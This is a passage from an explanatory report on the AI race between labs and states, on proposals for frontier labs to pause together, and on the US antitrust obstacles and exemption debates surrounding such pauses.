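Governments may care who wins as well as what they earn. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that each want to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each state's knowledge grows by chance, so the one that is behind may catch up. In each period a state can wait, use a less capable version that it understands well, or use the most capable version it can build. A state that uses its most capable version has a better chance of coming first, but it also runs a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too.

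They find that the danger depends on how hostile the states are and how far apart they are in the race, and that more hostility never reduces it. If hostility is moderate, or the weaker state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it doesn't cut corners, and the shared risk is lower than in a close race. If hostility is high and the weaker state is not far behind, it cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning, and the risk falls once it catches up.

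Hostility has the same effect with the laboratories' payoffs. If each laboratory subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, it gets 1.5 when both hold, 4 when it alone releases and 0.5 when both release. The condition becomes d^L ≥ 0.71, and at d = 0.8 the longest stable lag falls from four months to one.

The two papers disagree about what prevents restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's paper, firms want the same outcome once the risk is high enough, and they mainly lack a way to reach it. In the other, a hostile state that is slightly behind may prefer to gamble on continuing rather than join a halt, even if it can see everything its rival does. A promise that might work between two American companies could therefore fail between two governments.

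Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because it encourages states to use a more dangerous version than they otherwise would. This happens when competitors are not yet using the riskiest versions, and it reverses once the technology is safe enough. A safeguard trigger could have the same effect. If better filters lead Laboratory A to open a much stronger model to the public, the added danger of that model may offset the safety gained from the filters.

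### Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for companies to agree to stop together, which Felstead (2025) describes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. Under their scheme, testers examine the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers learn of the result and do the same. Work resumes only after researchers have analysed the capability, put precautions in place and met stated safety thresholds.

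This design makes a rival's progress a reason to hold back, whereas Laboratory A's trigger makes it a reason to release. If Laboratory B's model passed the 32-step attack, Laboratory A would also pause its similar models, so Laboratory B would not gain a market by reaching that capability first. Developers would have a reason to avoid test results that trigger a pause, so it matters who runs the tests. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and Felstead, an antitrust specialist, judged the legal risk of each.

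| Version | What commits the developers | Risk under US antitrust law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers, with outside testing and a duty to notify | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's own contract with one shared auditor, who tells the others when a model fails | Lower than for a pausing agreement, but real |
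| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None from complying with it |

### Why a joint delay may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors to stop making and selling products for a time, so a court might treat it the same way. The arithmetic of the two laboratories also applies to a price-fixing cartel, in which each member could profit by undercutting the others until they noticed.

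A safety rationale might not protect developers from antitrust liability. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't their customers. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and state attorneys general, whom federal officials don't control.

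He points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, are also evidence that the companies have an agreement. Without those features the companies are safer in court, but they take longer to notice a breach and have less reason to trust each other.

A company that pauses voluntarily and alone runs little antitrust risk because it has agreed to nothing. Courts have also held that rivals who merely anticipate and match each other's behaviour have not made an agreement. The tripwires published by Laboratory A and Laboratory B are unilateral decisions if each company wrote its policy independently. If they had discussed the wording beforehand, a plaintiff could argue that the two policies amounted to a contract.

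OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead thinks OpenAI could stop competing by its own decision, but would need the other company's consent to assist it, which might create an illegal agreement. The charter also doesn't define which projects qualify or how close they must be.

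On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object only to an agreement to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their case is weakest on whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

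### What an exemption would change

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because together these could protect them from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and that Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to letting a few companies write the rules.

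The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Officials often cite a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Under that statement, one laboratory could probably warn another about a jailbreak. But the statement doesn't settle whether they could agree on a release date, which a joint delay requires.

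The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research partnerships some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to registered joint ventures, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses rather than three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute their products. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses that are transparent, time-limited, open to review and tied to specific safety triggers.

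Companies could also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned agreement. It can say that it does not currently intend to sue, say that it would sue, or decline to answer. A favourable answer would not bind it later or stop private plaintiffs. New guidelines on collaboration between competitors would have the same limits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the old guidelines in December 2024 and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), were working on replacements as of July.

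A full exemption would go further because it would make a joint promise enforceable. Courts won't enforce an illegal contract, but with an exemption Laboratories A and B could agree that whichever released early would pay the other 1.5 for each month it had the market to itself. The early releaser would then keep 2.5 of its 4 each month, which is less than the 3 it earns by holding. Breaking the promise would be less profitable than holding however long the breach took to come to light, as long as it eventually did and the laboratory paid what it owed with interest.

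The same contract would suit two companies that wanted to keep a useful product scarce and expensive. An exemption therefore needs the limits that Felstead suggests, and someone outside the companies to decide when the danger has passed. The exemption also wouldn't bind Laboratory C, or protect the companies from competition law in other countries. A law requiring every developer to pause at a stated threshold would remove the antitrust problem, and would bind Laboratory C if it was in the United States. Felstead calls such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely one in the near term.

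Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such a slowdown needed special protection.

Laboratories A and B could shorten the lag without waiting for an answer if each separately hired an evaluator to report publicly each month whether its unrestricted model had gone to anyone outside the vetted group. If that cut the lag from five months to two, holding would be stable at d = 0.8, and neither company would have promised the other anything. Each would have to remain free to release whenever it chose, because a shared evaluator whose findings obliged both companies to act would amount to the mutual auditor and carry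 the same legal risk.
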